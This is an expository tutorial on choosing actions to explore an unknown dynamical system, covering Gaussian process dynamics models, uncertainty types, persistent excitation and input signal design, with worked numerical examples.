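# Choosing actions to explore an unknown dynamical system, and how that choice shapes the model learned from the data

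## Dynamics models, Gaussian processes and the data they need

A dynamical system is a machine or process, such as a robot arm or a chemical reactor, whose state changes over time, partly by its own laws and partly in response to outside actions. To control such a system, an engineer usually wants a dynamics model, which is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and the action applied. Sometimes the engineer can derive this function from physics. Otherwise, the engineer has to learn it from data, which can only be collected by acting on the system and recording what happens. The actions chosen therefore determine what data the model can learn from. Researchers study how to choose these actions under the names active learning, active exploration and, in the older control literature, experiment design for system identification.

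A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is a common small example. Two numbers describe its state, the angle and the angular velocity, and one number describes the action, the torque of the motor. Buisson-Fenet (2020), in *Actively Learning Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes*, simulated one whose torque had to stay between −5 and 5. Textbooks give the equations of an ideal pendulum, but suppose that nobody knows them for this one, because the bearing sticks and the motor does not deliver quite the torque on its label. The task is then to learn the function f in

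xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ

where xₜ is the state at time step t, uₜ is the action, and wₜ is random noise. It is convenient to join state and action into one list of numbers, z = (x, u), the state-action pair. For the pendulum z has three entries.

Experiments on physical machines take time, so only a limited number of steps is available. A large amount of data does not make up for a lack of variety. Buisson-Fenet gives the example of a humanoid robot with hundreds of sensors, each producing hundreds or thousands of readings a second. If the robot mostly stands still, the data are nearly useless for learning how it moves.

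Engineers who know part of the physics can write the next state as a known formula plus an unknown correction, and learn only the correction. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, set up the problem this way and treat a wholly unknown system as the case in which the known formula is zero, so the same learning method applies to both.

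### Gaussian process regression

Many different functions f can fit a small set of recorded transitions. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, explain that predictions many steps ahead soon leave the region where data exist. There the best-fitting function is essentially arbitrary, but using it alone gives no indication that its predictions are uncertain. The paper's method, PILCO, keeps a probability distribution over all the plausible functions and uses the spread of that distribution to represent this uncertainty.

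A Gaussian process (GP) is such a distribution. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's (2006) textbook on GPs, defines a GP as a set of random variables, possibly infinite, in which every finite selection follows a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values of f, so its values at any finite list of state-action pairs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel fully determine the GP. The mean function is often set to zero for simplicity, and the kernel gives the covariance between the values of f at any two inputs.

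The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

k(z, z′) = s² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The signal variance s² sets how far the function typically deviates from its mean. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. The function takes nearly the same value at two inputs much closer together than ℓ, while its value at one input gives almost no information about its value at another several length scales away.

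All this is the prior, the distribution before any data. Now suppose the experimenter has made n measurements at inputs z₁, …, zₙ and collected the results in a list y, each result being the true value of f plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Conditioning the prior on these results gives the posterior, which is again a GP. At any new input z its mean and variance are

μ(z) = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(z) = k(z, z) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

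K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs. The column c holds the n kernel values between the new input z and the measured inputs, and cᵀ is c written as a row. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means matrix inversion. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured results, with weights that depend on how near each measured input is to z. The variance is its prior value k(z, z) minus the amount by which the measurements reduce uncertainty about f at z.

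A single measurement shows how the formulas work. Suppose the input is one number, ℓ = 1, s² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, and the measurement is taken at 0. Then K is the number 1, and the variance at distance d from the measurement is 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01. The table gives the results for two readings, 0.5 and −2.

| Distance from the measurement | Kernel value | Mean if the reading is 0.5 | Mean if the reading is −2 | Variance in either case |
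|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.98 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.27 | 0.98 |

At the measured point, almost all the uncertainty is gone, and what remains is about the size of the noise. One length scale away, nearly two thirds of the prior variance remains. Two length scales away, the measurement has almost no effect, and the mean has returned towards the prior mean of zero.

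The last column is the same for both readings because the variance formula does not contain y. As long as the hyperparameters (ℓ, s² and σ²) stay fixed, the variance depends on where the measurements were made, not on their values. This makes it possible to score a candidate measurement, before making it, by how much it would reduce the model's uncertainty.

In practice nobody knows the hyperparameters in advance. The usual course is to choose the values under which the recorded results would have been most probable, which for a GP means minimising

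yᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y + log det(K + σ²I)

The first term is large when the results do not fit the kernel, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit anything. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this function can have several local minima, so the chosen hyperparameters may depend on where the search starts. When the results help to set the hyperparameters, they indirectly influence the variance.

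Rasmussen and Williams show how a wrong length scale distorts both the fitted function and the noise estimate. They drew data from a GP with the same settings as the example above (a noise standard deviation of 0.1 is a variance of 0.01), then fixed the length scale at a wrong value and re-optimised the other two hyperparameters. With a length scale of 0.3, the estimated noise fell to almost zero and the fitted function bent to pass through every point. With a length scale of 3, the noise estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.89, and the fit became a slowly varying curve with much of the variation in the data attributed to noise. The data clearly favoured the true length scale over both alternatives in this example, but detecting hyperparameter errors that would otherwise go unnoticed requires testing the model.

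### From one curve to a pendulum

A GP of this kind has a single output, but the pendulum's next state has two components, so the usual approach is to fit a separate GP to each. Scampicchio and colleagues call this the most common modelling choice, and Deisenroth and colleagues use it in PILCO. Both GPs take the whole state-action pair as input. PILCO also gives each input its own length scale, since an angle and a torque have different units and the dynamics may be more sensitive to one than to the other. Each of the pendulum's two GPs therefore has three length scales, a signal variance and a noise variance, which makes ten hyperparameters in all.

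Separate GPs cannot use information about one component to predict another, and a single length scale per input assumes that the function varies equally fast everywhere. Buisson-Fenet describes both as weaknesses for nonlinear systems but accepts them to focus on exploration.

PILCO's GPs learn the change in the state, xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, instead of the next state. Where there are no data, the mean falls back to zero change, so the model predicts that the pendulum stays where it is. If the GPs learned the next state directly, they would predict that the pendulum jumps to angle zero from wherever it was. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that data constrain the model in the regions sampled, while prior structure shapes its predictions elsewhere. The reliability of the variance also depends on the choice of kernel and hyperparameters.

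Anyone planning an experiment should know what these formulas leave out.

- They predict a single step. Longer forecasts have to chain one prediction into the next, carrying the uncertainty along, and the methods for doing so are approximations.
- They treat the inputs as exact. On a real pendulum the sensor that reads the next angle with some error read the current one with error too. Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics*, assume noise-free inputs for simplicity, and Scampicchio and colleagues assume that the full state is observed without noise.
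- Their cost grows with the cube of the number of data points, so that twice the data takes about eight times the computing. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples from a robot arm and used an approximation built on 4,096 of them.

Because a GP's computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points, a small, informative dataset saves computation as well as time on the machine. This growth also leads some researchers to use a simpler relative of the GP, a weighted sum of fixed nonlinear functions with a Gaussian prior on the weights. Schoellig and colleagues note that its computation time grows only in proportion to the amount of data, but that it is less flexible. Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use a model of this type and update it as the data stream in. They also choose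 in advance a region of interest, the set of states and inputs over which they want the model to be accurate. Without such a region, there is no definite way to say whether a model is good.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The quantity v(z) describes uncertainty about the function f. The predictive variance for a noisy measurement at z also includes the noise variance, giving v(z) + σ². The first term is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and can be reduced by collecting more. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system or the sensors and remains however long the experiment goes on. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give even odds in both cases, but looking the word up in a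 dictionary removes the uncertainty about its meaning, while the coin flip stays uncertain.

This distinction affects where an algorithm explores. Suppose a rattling bearing makes one part of the pendulum's range noisy. An algorithm that went wherever its predictions were worst would keep returning there and learn nothing, while one that followed v(z) would move on once it had enough data.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a feature to the data can make apparent randomness learnable. If the pendulum's motor weakens as it warms up and nobody records its temperature, the effect looks like noise, but recording the temperature makes it part of f. The fits with wrong length scales show a similar ambiguity within the model, because the same variation can be fitted as part of the function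 under one setting and as noise under another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split itself is too coarse and has confused the field.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples from the same source will reduce and a part "removable only by changing where the data comes from". The one-measurement example shows both parts. Repeating the measurement at 0 a hundred times reduces the variance there from 0.01 to 0.0001, but the variance at distance 1 only falls from 0.64 to 0.63, and no number of further repeats will bring it below that. A single extra measurement at 2 cuts it to 0.36. This distinction matters for choosing actions. If a pendulum only ever rocks gently about its lowest point, more data improves the model there but leaves the upright position as uncertain as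 it was.

### A state has to be reached

Making the extra measurement at 2 was easy because the experimenter in that example could measure anywhere. Much of the theory of active learning developed around problems like this. The standard one is sensor placement, such as deciding where to put a few thermometers along a line, given a GP model of the temperature. Buisson-Fenet notes that the variance does not depend on the readings, so if the hyperparameters are fixed, one can choose every position in advance and install all the thermometers at once.

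The experimenter can directly set only one of the three numbers in the pendulum's state-action pair, the torque. The angle and the velocity result from earlier torques. To collect data at a chosen state, such as upright and turning at two radians per second, the experimenter has to drive the pendulum there, which depends on the dynamics that the data are meant to reveal. Reichel and Hirche (2026), in *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes*, call this the fundamental difficulty: the trajectory has to be planned without a model, and building the model requires steering into regions where the dynamics are most uncertain.

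Buisson-Fenet and colleagues describe some of the consequences. It is hard to know in advance how many steps the system will need to reach a given state. A controller designed on the estimated dynamics may miss that state, so the intended data point is never collected. However, the system passes through other states on the way, which provides information that has no counterpart in the sensor problem. The variance still depends only on where the measurements fall, but this is less useful because those locations now depend on f.

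Buisson-Fenet observes that with unlimited torque, the system could go anywhere from one time step to the next, and the problem would reduce to sensor placement. With a weak motor, the pendulum may need several swings to gain enough energy to reach the top, and some combinations of angle and velocity may be unreachable. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) build this limit into the goal they set in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*. They argue that an experimenter can rarely query a system at an arbitrary state-action pair, and can only run a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) and observe the resulting trajectory. They define the reachable set as the state-action pairs that some allowed policy can visit within one run, and require the model to converge to the true dynamics only on that set. This restriction is sensible because no choice of actions could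 produce data from outside the set.

### The loop

Since a good plan needs a model and a good model needs data, experimenters work in rounds:

1. Choose the actions for the next stretch of the experiment, using the current model if there is one. The rule for doing so is the exploration policy.
2. Run them on the real system and record every state, action and next state.
3. Refit the model, hyperparameters included, to all the data so far.
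4. Test it, and stop if it is accurate enough over the region of interest or if the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to choosing actions.

Published methods differ mainly in how they carry out the first step and how much data they collect before refitting. PILCO chooses the policy that its model predicts will do best at a given task, runs it, adds the data and repeats until it has learned the task. Sukhija and colleagues choose the policy expected to give the most information about f. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) applies the same idea to soft robots, with a reward for each run based on the epistemic uncertainty remaining after earlier runs. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues try both refitting after every step and refitting only after a whole planned sequence; the second takes much less computation.

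Before any data is collected, a GP with a squared-exponential kernel has the same variance s² at every state-action pair, so it gives no reason to prefer one action to another. PILCO applies random torques in its first round.

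## How the choice of actions determines what the model sees

PILCO's random first round is already an exploration policy, and it shapes the first model just as a planned one would. The influence runs along a chain:

policy → distribution of trajectories → visited state-action pairs → kernel matrix → posterior mean and variance

Running a policy on the true dynamics f produces a trajectory of states and actions. Noise makes the trajectory differ from run to run, so the policy determines a probability distribution over trajectories. The state-action pairs visited in each run, z₁, …, zₙ, are used to compute the kernel matrix K, which appears in the formulas for the posterior. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) describes these steps for repeated runs, where K is computed from every transition in the runs kept for fitting.

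The policy affects the model only through the state-action pairs it visits and the next states it records. If two policies produced the same data, the fitted GPs would be identical, even if one policy was more sophisticated. Information can be lost at each step from policy to model, and later steps cannot recover it.

Most of the ways of losing it show up in a system small enough to work through by hand:

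x′ = 0.9x + u, with u between −1 and 1

Here x′ is the next state. Without input, the state shrinks by a tenth at each step, and under a constant input u it settles at 10u, so it can get close to 10 and −10. The learner must estimate the two coefficients, 0.9 and 1, from data.

### Reach and hold time

Suppose the experimenter draws each input independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Each input then has variance 1/3, and the long-run variance V of the state satisfies V = 0.81V + 1/3, so V = 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. The state's magnitude exceeds 4 only about twice in a thousand steps, because successive inputs mostly cancel. By contrast, holding the input at its maximum, u = 1, for 15 steps takes the state from zero to 10(1 − 0.9¹⁵) = 7.9.

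For a GP with a length scale of 1, a state of 8 is four length scales beyond nearly all of the data from the random policy. The GP's variance there stays almost equal to its prior value, and running the random policy ten times longer would hardly change that.

An obvious remedy is to hold each random input for several steps. The table gives long-run averages for different hold times. The last two columns give the standard errors of the two estimated coefficients, relative to those for a hold of one step. These apply when the total number of steps is fixed and noise is too small to move the state much.

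| Steps each input is held | Standard deviation of the state | Correlation of state and input | Error in the state coefficient | Error in the input coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.08 |
| 15 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 3.08 |

Holding the input constant for longer spreads the state out, which at first makes the state's coefficient much easier to estimate. But during a very long hold, the state settles near 10u, and from then on state and input carry the same information. Once x = 10u, the next state equals the current one, so any coefficients a and b with 10a + b = 10 fit perfectly, including a = 1 and b = 0, which would mean the input has no effect. Only the steps just after a switch are informative, and there are few of them with a hold of 100 steps. In this system a hold of 5 to 15 steps is a reasonable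 compromise, but choosing it requires some idea of how quickly the system settles.

### Data collected under feedback

Many machines cannot run without a controller, so engineers often have to learn from data collected under a feedback rule. With the rule u = −0.5x, the example becomes x′ = 0.9x − 0.5x = 0.4x, so the data can determine only the number 0.4. Every pair of coefficients (a, b) with a − 0.5b = 0.4 fits equally well, including the true pair (0.9, 1), the pair (0.4, 0) and the pair (1.4, 2).

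Random disturbances keep the state moving, but they do not resolve the ambiguity, because the input still follows the state exactly. The ambiguity is harmless while the same rule stays in force, but it becomes dangerous when somebody uses the model to design a new one. For example, the pair (0.4, 0) predicts that the state will shrink to 0.4 of its value at each step under the rule u = 0.5x, so the rule looks safe, but on the real system the state grows by 40 per cent at each step.

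A GP on the state-action pair has a similar problem, because all the visited pairs lie on the line u = −0.5x. With the kernel settings of the earlier one-measurement example, even a complete and noise-free record of f along the line would leave a variance of 1 − exp(−d²) at distance d from it. The pair x = 2, u = 1 lies 1.8 length scales away, so its variance stays at 0.96 however long the controller runs. This high variance correctly reflects the lack of data there, but it depends on the hyperparameters being right. If state and action have separate length scales, as in PILCO, data on a line cannot determine both. Many combinations give exactly the same kernel matrix, including one with an extremely long length scale for the action, which amounts to assuming that the action has no effect. With that setting, the GP predicts a next state of about 0.8 for x = 2, u = 1 with a small variance,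 although the true value is 2.8.

Adding a little random noise to the input cures this. Under u = −0.5x + η, where η is fresh noise at every step, the input no longer follows the state exactly, and the part of x′ that varies with η shows the effect of the input. The price depends on how large η is compared with the disturbances already acting on the system. For a standard error of 0.1 in the input coefficient:

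- if η has a tenth of the disturbance's standard deviation, the experiment takes about 10,000 steps and the variance of the state rises by 1 per cent;
- if η has half of it, 400 steps are enough, but the variance rises by 25 per cent.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, work out how much performance a learner loses when it has to control a linear system well while learning it. LQR is the standard problem of keeping a linear system near zero while minimizing a quadratic cost. If x′ = Ax + Bu plus noise and the controller applies u = Kx, then for any matrix Δ, the system (A − ΔK, B + Δ) behaves identically to the true one under that controller. A learner that sticks to the controller it estimates to be best therefore cannot tell these systems apart.

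A short calculation gives the size of the unavoidable loss in performance. Adding noise of variance s² to the actions over T steps causes a loss proportional to Ts². The noise also reduces the squared error in the estimates to about 1/(Ts²), and the resulting error in the controller causes a loss of about 1/s² over T steps. The sum is smallest when s² is about 1/√T, which makes the total loss proportional to √T. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth for linear systems in general, and that adding plain random noise to the best controller for the current estimates achieves it. Elaborate exploration therefore does not improve the rate for linear systems, although this result does not carry over to nonlinear ones.

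The noise is sometimes unnecessary. If the engineer already knows that the input coefficient is 1, the closed-loop value 0.4 gives the other coefficient, 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. In *Controller Identifiability*, Liu (2026) finds a general condition for systems close to a known starting model. Some changes to the model cannot be detected while the system runs under the starting model's optimal feedback. If none of these changes alters the optimal feedback, the extra cost need grow only with the logarithm of T. If any of them does, the extra cost grows with √T, as in the example with both coefficients unknown.

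The controller can also supply the variety. Running u = −0.5x for a while and then u = −0.3x gives closed-loop values of 0.4 and 0.6, enough to solve for the two unknowns. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that, for a common class of linear models, a controller of high enough order or with a long enough delay needs no added signal. A sufficiently rich added signal works with any controller, so it is safer when nobody has checked the controller's structure.

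### Repeated and neighbouring measurements

Even when a policy goes to useful places, it may keep returning to the same ones. In the one-measurement example, repeating the measurement at 0 barely reduced the variance one length scale away. The effect is even smaller two length scales away, where the variance is 0.982 after one measurement and still 0.982 after a hundred.

The loss is visible in K, where 100 repeats make every entry 1, so all the rows are identical and the matrix holds the information of a single row. *Learning Stable Nonparametric Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) notes that, without a noise term, the squared-exponential kernel matrix is guaranteed to be invertible only if no input occurs twice. Adding the noise variance σ² to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible but adds no information.

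Near-repeats are much more common than exact repeats on a real machine, because the state cannot jump and consecutive measurements fall close together. Two inputs a tenth of a length scale apart have a kernel value of 0.995, so the second adds little beyond another noisy measurement of almost the same value. Recording a pendulum ten times as often therefore produces ten times as many data points along the same trajectory. Because a GP's computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, this takes a thousand times as much computation for a small gain.

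Consecutive samples are also statistically dependent. In the example with independent random inputs, neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.9. The average state over 1,000 steps is therefore as variable as the average of about 53 independent draws, so the run covers the state space less thoroughly than its length suggests. The regression formulas remain valid because the noise at each step is new and the formulas hold for whatever inputs occurred. But if test samples are chosen at random, most of them will closely resemble a sample in the training data.

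Dependence also makes guarantees harder to prove. In *High Effort, Low Gain*, Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025) call the strong correlation within a single trajectory a key challenge for analysis with limited data. A common solution is to replace independence with a weaker requirement, as Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) do in their proofs in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*. The requirement concerns the space of model features, which are the known functions of state and action whose weights the learner estimates. At any moment in the run, whatever has happened so far, the trajectory must have at least some fixed probability of moving a fixed distance along any given direction in that space within the next few steps. Such a trajectory may move slowly, but it cannot stay still along any direction forever. The feedback rule u = −0.5x without added noise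 does not meet this requirement, because all the state-action pairs it produces lie on one line.

### Predictions where there are no data

Some of the state-action space will remain unvisited, but the GP still makes predictions there. With a squared-exponential kernel, as in the one-measurement example, the predicted mean returns to the prior mean and the variance to the prior variance s².

This is cautious only if the prior was wide enough. Suppose the GP predicts the next state with a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation s of 1.3, matching the spread of the random data. The true system moves from x = 8 with no input to 7.2. The GP predicts about zero with a standard deviation of 1.3, so the true value is more than five standard deviations from the prediction. The states the policy visited help set s, so they affect the GP's uncertainty even in places the policy never reached.

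The consequences grow when an engineer runs the model forward, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Beckers and Hirche (2018), in *Equilibrium Distributions and Stability Analysis of Gaussian Process State Space Models*, prove that when a GP with this kernel predicts the next state, its trajectories are always bounded. They trained one on 441 evenly spread points from a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, within the square from −3 to 3. From (−1.8, 0), the real trajectory stayed inside the square and the predicted one followed it closely. From (2.2, 0), the real system diverged while the prediction stayed bounded. The predicted variance did increase, which could have alerted anyone who checked it, but the mean alone looked stable.

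*Stability of Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Beckers and Hirche, 2018), a companion paper on the mean prediction, proves that such a model always has at least one equilibrium, a state at which it predicts no further movement, even if the real system has none. Learning the change in the state, as PILCO does, replaces this artefact with another, in which the predicted state nearly stops somewhere outside the data. A linear kernel would instead continue the trend outwards, which is right for the linear example but may be badly wrong for a pendulum.

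For forecasts of many steps there is a simple bound. Suppose the one-step error is never more than ε, and the true dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step. The error after the next step is then at most ε plus L times the present error. Repeating this k times from a correct starting state gives

error after k steps ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε. With L = 1, it can grow to kε after k steps, and with L = 1.1, the bound after 50 steps is more than 1,100ε. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes the same three regimes. The effect of a small model error therefore depends heavily on the system.

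*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), which proves the bound in this form, also requires the one-step error to stay below ε at every state and action the forecast visits. Low error on the training data does not guarantee this. Once a predicted trajectory leaves the region where data exist, ε is no longer small, and the error made there can push the next prediction further out. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also identifies local errors as especially damaging in trajectories that move beyond the training data. An exploration policy therefore has to cover the states that the model's forecasts will pass through in use, which may differ from the states that are easy to visit.

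### Persistent excitation

For linear systems, control theorists have an exact condition on the inputs that rules out the failures described above. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order k if the sequence and its shifts by 1, 2, ..., k − 1 steps, all cut to equal length, are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

For the one-state example, the relevant order is 2, and three inputs are enough to test it. The rows are (u₀, u₁) and (u₁, u₂), which are linearly dependent exactly when u₀u₂ = u₁².

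- A constant input such as 1, 1, 1 fails, since 1 × 1 = 1².
- The feedback rule u = −0.5x without noise produces inputs in the proportion 1, 0.4, 0.16, and 1 × 0.16 = 0.4², so it fails too.
- The sequence 1, 0, 1 passes. Starting from x = 0 without noise, it gives the states 0, 1 and 0.9. The step from 0 to 1 shows that the input coefficient is 1, and the step from 1 to 0.9 shows the other coefficient.

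The general result is Willems' fundamental lemma, which applies to controllable linear systems, those whose inputs can steer the state anywhere. If the state has n entries and the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1, the recorded state-action pairs span the joint space of states and actions, and without noise they determine the system. With m inputs, this requires at least (n + 1)(m + 1) − 1 time steps, which is 3 for the example and 132 for a machine with 18 state entries and 6 inputs.

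The condition is stronger than any single experiment needs. In the example, a constant input of 1 identifies the system if the state starts at 0, because the state then changes while the input stays constant. It fails if the state starts at 10, because the state then stays constant too. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) prove in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* that an input works for every controllable linear system and every starting state if and only if it is persistently exciting of the required order. An experimenter who must choose the whole input in advance, knowing only the system's size, therefore needs persistent excitation. One who can adjust the inputs during the experiment may need fewer steps.

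Prior knowledge relaxes the condition further. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues study a learner that must find the true system in a finite list of candidates. The inputs then only have to excite the parts in which the candidates differ. If the candidates differ only in one entry of A, the learner may not need to use most of the inputs.

Noise makes almost any set of rows linearly independent. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) points out that noisy data can pass the rank test and still give poor results. It replaces the test with a lower limit on the smallest singular value of the data matrix, which measures how far the data extend in their weakest direction. *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (2023) uses a closely related condition for noisy linear systems, based on the average of zzᵀ over the recorded data vectors z, and proves that random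 inputs satisfy it with high probability after a certain minimum time. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue of this average for the state-action pair is 0.33 when each input lasts one step and 0.035 when it lasts 100. Both experiments pass the rank test, but the second has about a tenth of the variance in its weakest direction.

Persistent excitation also conflicts with normal operation. *Persistently Exciting Tube MPC* (2015) notes that a controller cannot hold a system at a steady state and excite it persistently at the same time. Even a year of data from a plant at one operating point may therefore contain little information about the plant's dynamics.

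### Why a nonlinear system also needs coverage

Persistent excitation is enough to learn a linear system because the same few coefficients apply everywhere. Data with a spread of 1.3 determine how the example behaves near 10, provided the learner knows that it is linear. A nonlinear system may behave differently near 10, and if it does, the learner needs data from that region, however rich the inputs are.

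Musavi and colleagues construct a case in which the two come apart completely. Their system is

x′ = a f(x − 4) + b u + w

where f is zero for negative arguments and rises smoothly above zero, and a and b are both 1 but unknown to the learner. The inputs are independent and uniform between −2 and 2, and the disturbance w lies between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, the state can never exceed 3, because the first term stays switched off and the other two add up to at most 3. The random input excites the linear part as well as anybody could wish, and the estimate of b converges to its true value. The estimate of a never moves from its initial guess. Holding u at 2 would not help by itself either, as the disturbance would still have to exceed its limit. With these inputs no data about a exist, however long the run. With unbounded Gaussian noise the state would get there eventually, but in a version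 with many state entries the probability of doing so at any step falls exponentially with their number.

The example depends on a function that is exactly flat in one region but not in another. Musavi and colleagues prove that random inputs do suffice, under some conditions on stability and noise, when the features are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. Sines and polynomials are real-analytic, and their behaviour in any small region determines their behaviour everywhere. The result assumes that the learner knows the features and has to learn only their weights. A GP has no finite list of known features, so in practice it needs data within roughly a length scale of every place where its predictions must be accurate.

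This is also why the traditional quality measures for input signals are unreliable for nonlinear systems. According to *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), an input with a good range of frequencies and amplitudes can be expected to spread the states of a linear system well too. That inference fails for a nonlinear system, so one has to look at the states themselves. If the input enters linearly and only the state enters nonlinearly, the data need only fill the state space. Otherwise they have to fill the joint space of states and actions, which is a much larger task. At ten length scales per entry, the pendulum's three-entry state-action pair gives 1,000 cells, and a six-entry pair gives a million.

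Good coverage is necessary for learning an accurate model, but it is not sufficient. *Diagnostic Certificates of Data Quality and Regression Identifiability for Koopman Identification* (2026) treats coverage as an early check, because states that look well spread can become collinear once a method transforms them into the features it fits. Visiting a larger share of cells also does not always lower the error. In simulations from 2019 of a running robot with 18 state entries, Buisson-Fenet and colleagues found that a rule that looked one step ahead covered 67 per cent of the region of interest, with an RMSE of 5.4. A signal that switched pseudo-randomly between two values covered only 51 per cent but had a slightly lower RMSE of 5.1. On the pendulum, higher coverage did come with lower error. The one-step rule covered 10.5 per cent with an error of 9.9, while their best planning method covered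 46 per cent with an error of 1.4.

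## Random and preset input signals, and when they are enough

The simplest exploration policies choose actions without using a model. Some draw actions at random as the experiment runs, and others play back a signal that the engineer computed beforehand. Both kinds need no data to start and almost no computation. They are not always worse than more elaborate methods. On the simulated running robot of Buisson-Fenet and colleagues, a binary sequence did about as well as planned exploration.

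### The signals and what they excite

Random actions drawn independently at every step are a form of white noise, which has the same expected power at every frequency. Many machines respond weakly to fast changes, so much of that power has little effect. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related problem: in systems that add up their actions, independent actions keep undoing earlier progress. A cart that moves one unit left or right at random is typically about 10 units from its start after 100 steps, whereas 100 steps in one direction would take it 100 units. One remedy is to hold each random action for several steps, as in the earlier example.

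A pseudorandom binary sequence switches between two levels, usually the lowest and highest actions allowed. The switching pattern can come from a shift register, a short chain of bits with feedback. A 10-bit register can run for 1,023 steps before it repeats. *Yet another introduction to linear dynamical systems control* (2020) describes the sequence as an imitation of white noise, and notes that a single amplitude is enough for a linear system but not for a nonlinear one. If a machine responds to u², where u is the action, and the levels are −1 and 1, then u² is always 1 and its effect looks like a constant offset. Musavi and colleagues describe a similar system that responds to sin(u). If the levels are −π and π, the sine is zero at every step, so its coefficient can't be learned from any amount of data.

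A chirp is a sine wave whose frequency changes steadily, so that it passes through every frequency in a chosen interval. A multisine plays many sine waves at once:

u(t) = Σₖ Aₖ sin(2πk f₀ t + φₖ)

Here f₀ is one divided by the period of the whole signal, and Aₖ and φₖ are the amplitude and phase of the k-th wave. *PNLSS Toolbox 1.0* (2021), a software package for fitting nonlinear models, draws the phases at random between 0 and 2π and scales the result to a chosen root-mean-square level. It can also limit the signal to odd multiples of f₀. A linear system in steady state responds only at the frequencies in its input, so a repeatable response at the even multiples indicates nonlinear behaviour. Differences between one period and the next indicate noise.

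Coloured noise is random but changes more slowly than white noise. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) defines it as noise whose power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, with β = 0 for white noise, 1 for pink and 2 for red. It can be generated by filtering white noise, or by drawing random frequency components scaled to match that power and converting them into a time signal. With a larger β, the signal changes direction less often and wanders further. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) found that random two-dimensional paths generated with white noise stayed too close to the centre, and concluded that white noise suits a smaller space and red noise a larger one.

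Most of the evidence on noise colour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises two comparisons, in which pink noise worked best for algorithms that reuse old data and β = 0.5 worked best for algorithms that learn only from their current policy. Both comparisons looked at how well the algorithms learned tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of a dynamics model. Arbelaiz and colleagues used pink noise to learn the dynamics of a system with two resting states, as one of the baselines they compared with planned inputs.

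The last option is to draw a feedback policy at random, such as a small neural network with random weights, and run it for an episode. Such a policy can produce sustained, coordinated motion, which independent random actions rarely do. Within one episode, however, the state fully determines the action, which causes the same ambiguity as the rule u = −0.5x. Drawing a new policy for each episode provides data on different actions in similar states.

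### Setting the amplitude and the hold time

In the example x′ = 0.9x + u, with u between −1 and 1, the choice of signal changes the spread of the state about tenfold.

| Signal | Long-run standard deviation of the state |
|---|---|
| Sine wave with a period of 6 steps | 0.7 |
| Uniform random, new at every step | 1.3 |
| Binary random, new at every step | 2.3 |
| Uniform random, held for 15 steps | 4.1 |
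| Sine wave with a period of 60 steps | 5.0 |
| Binary random, held for 15 steps | 7.1 |

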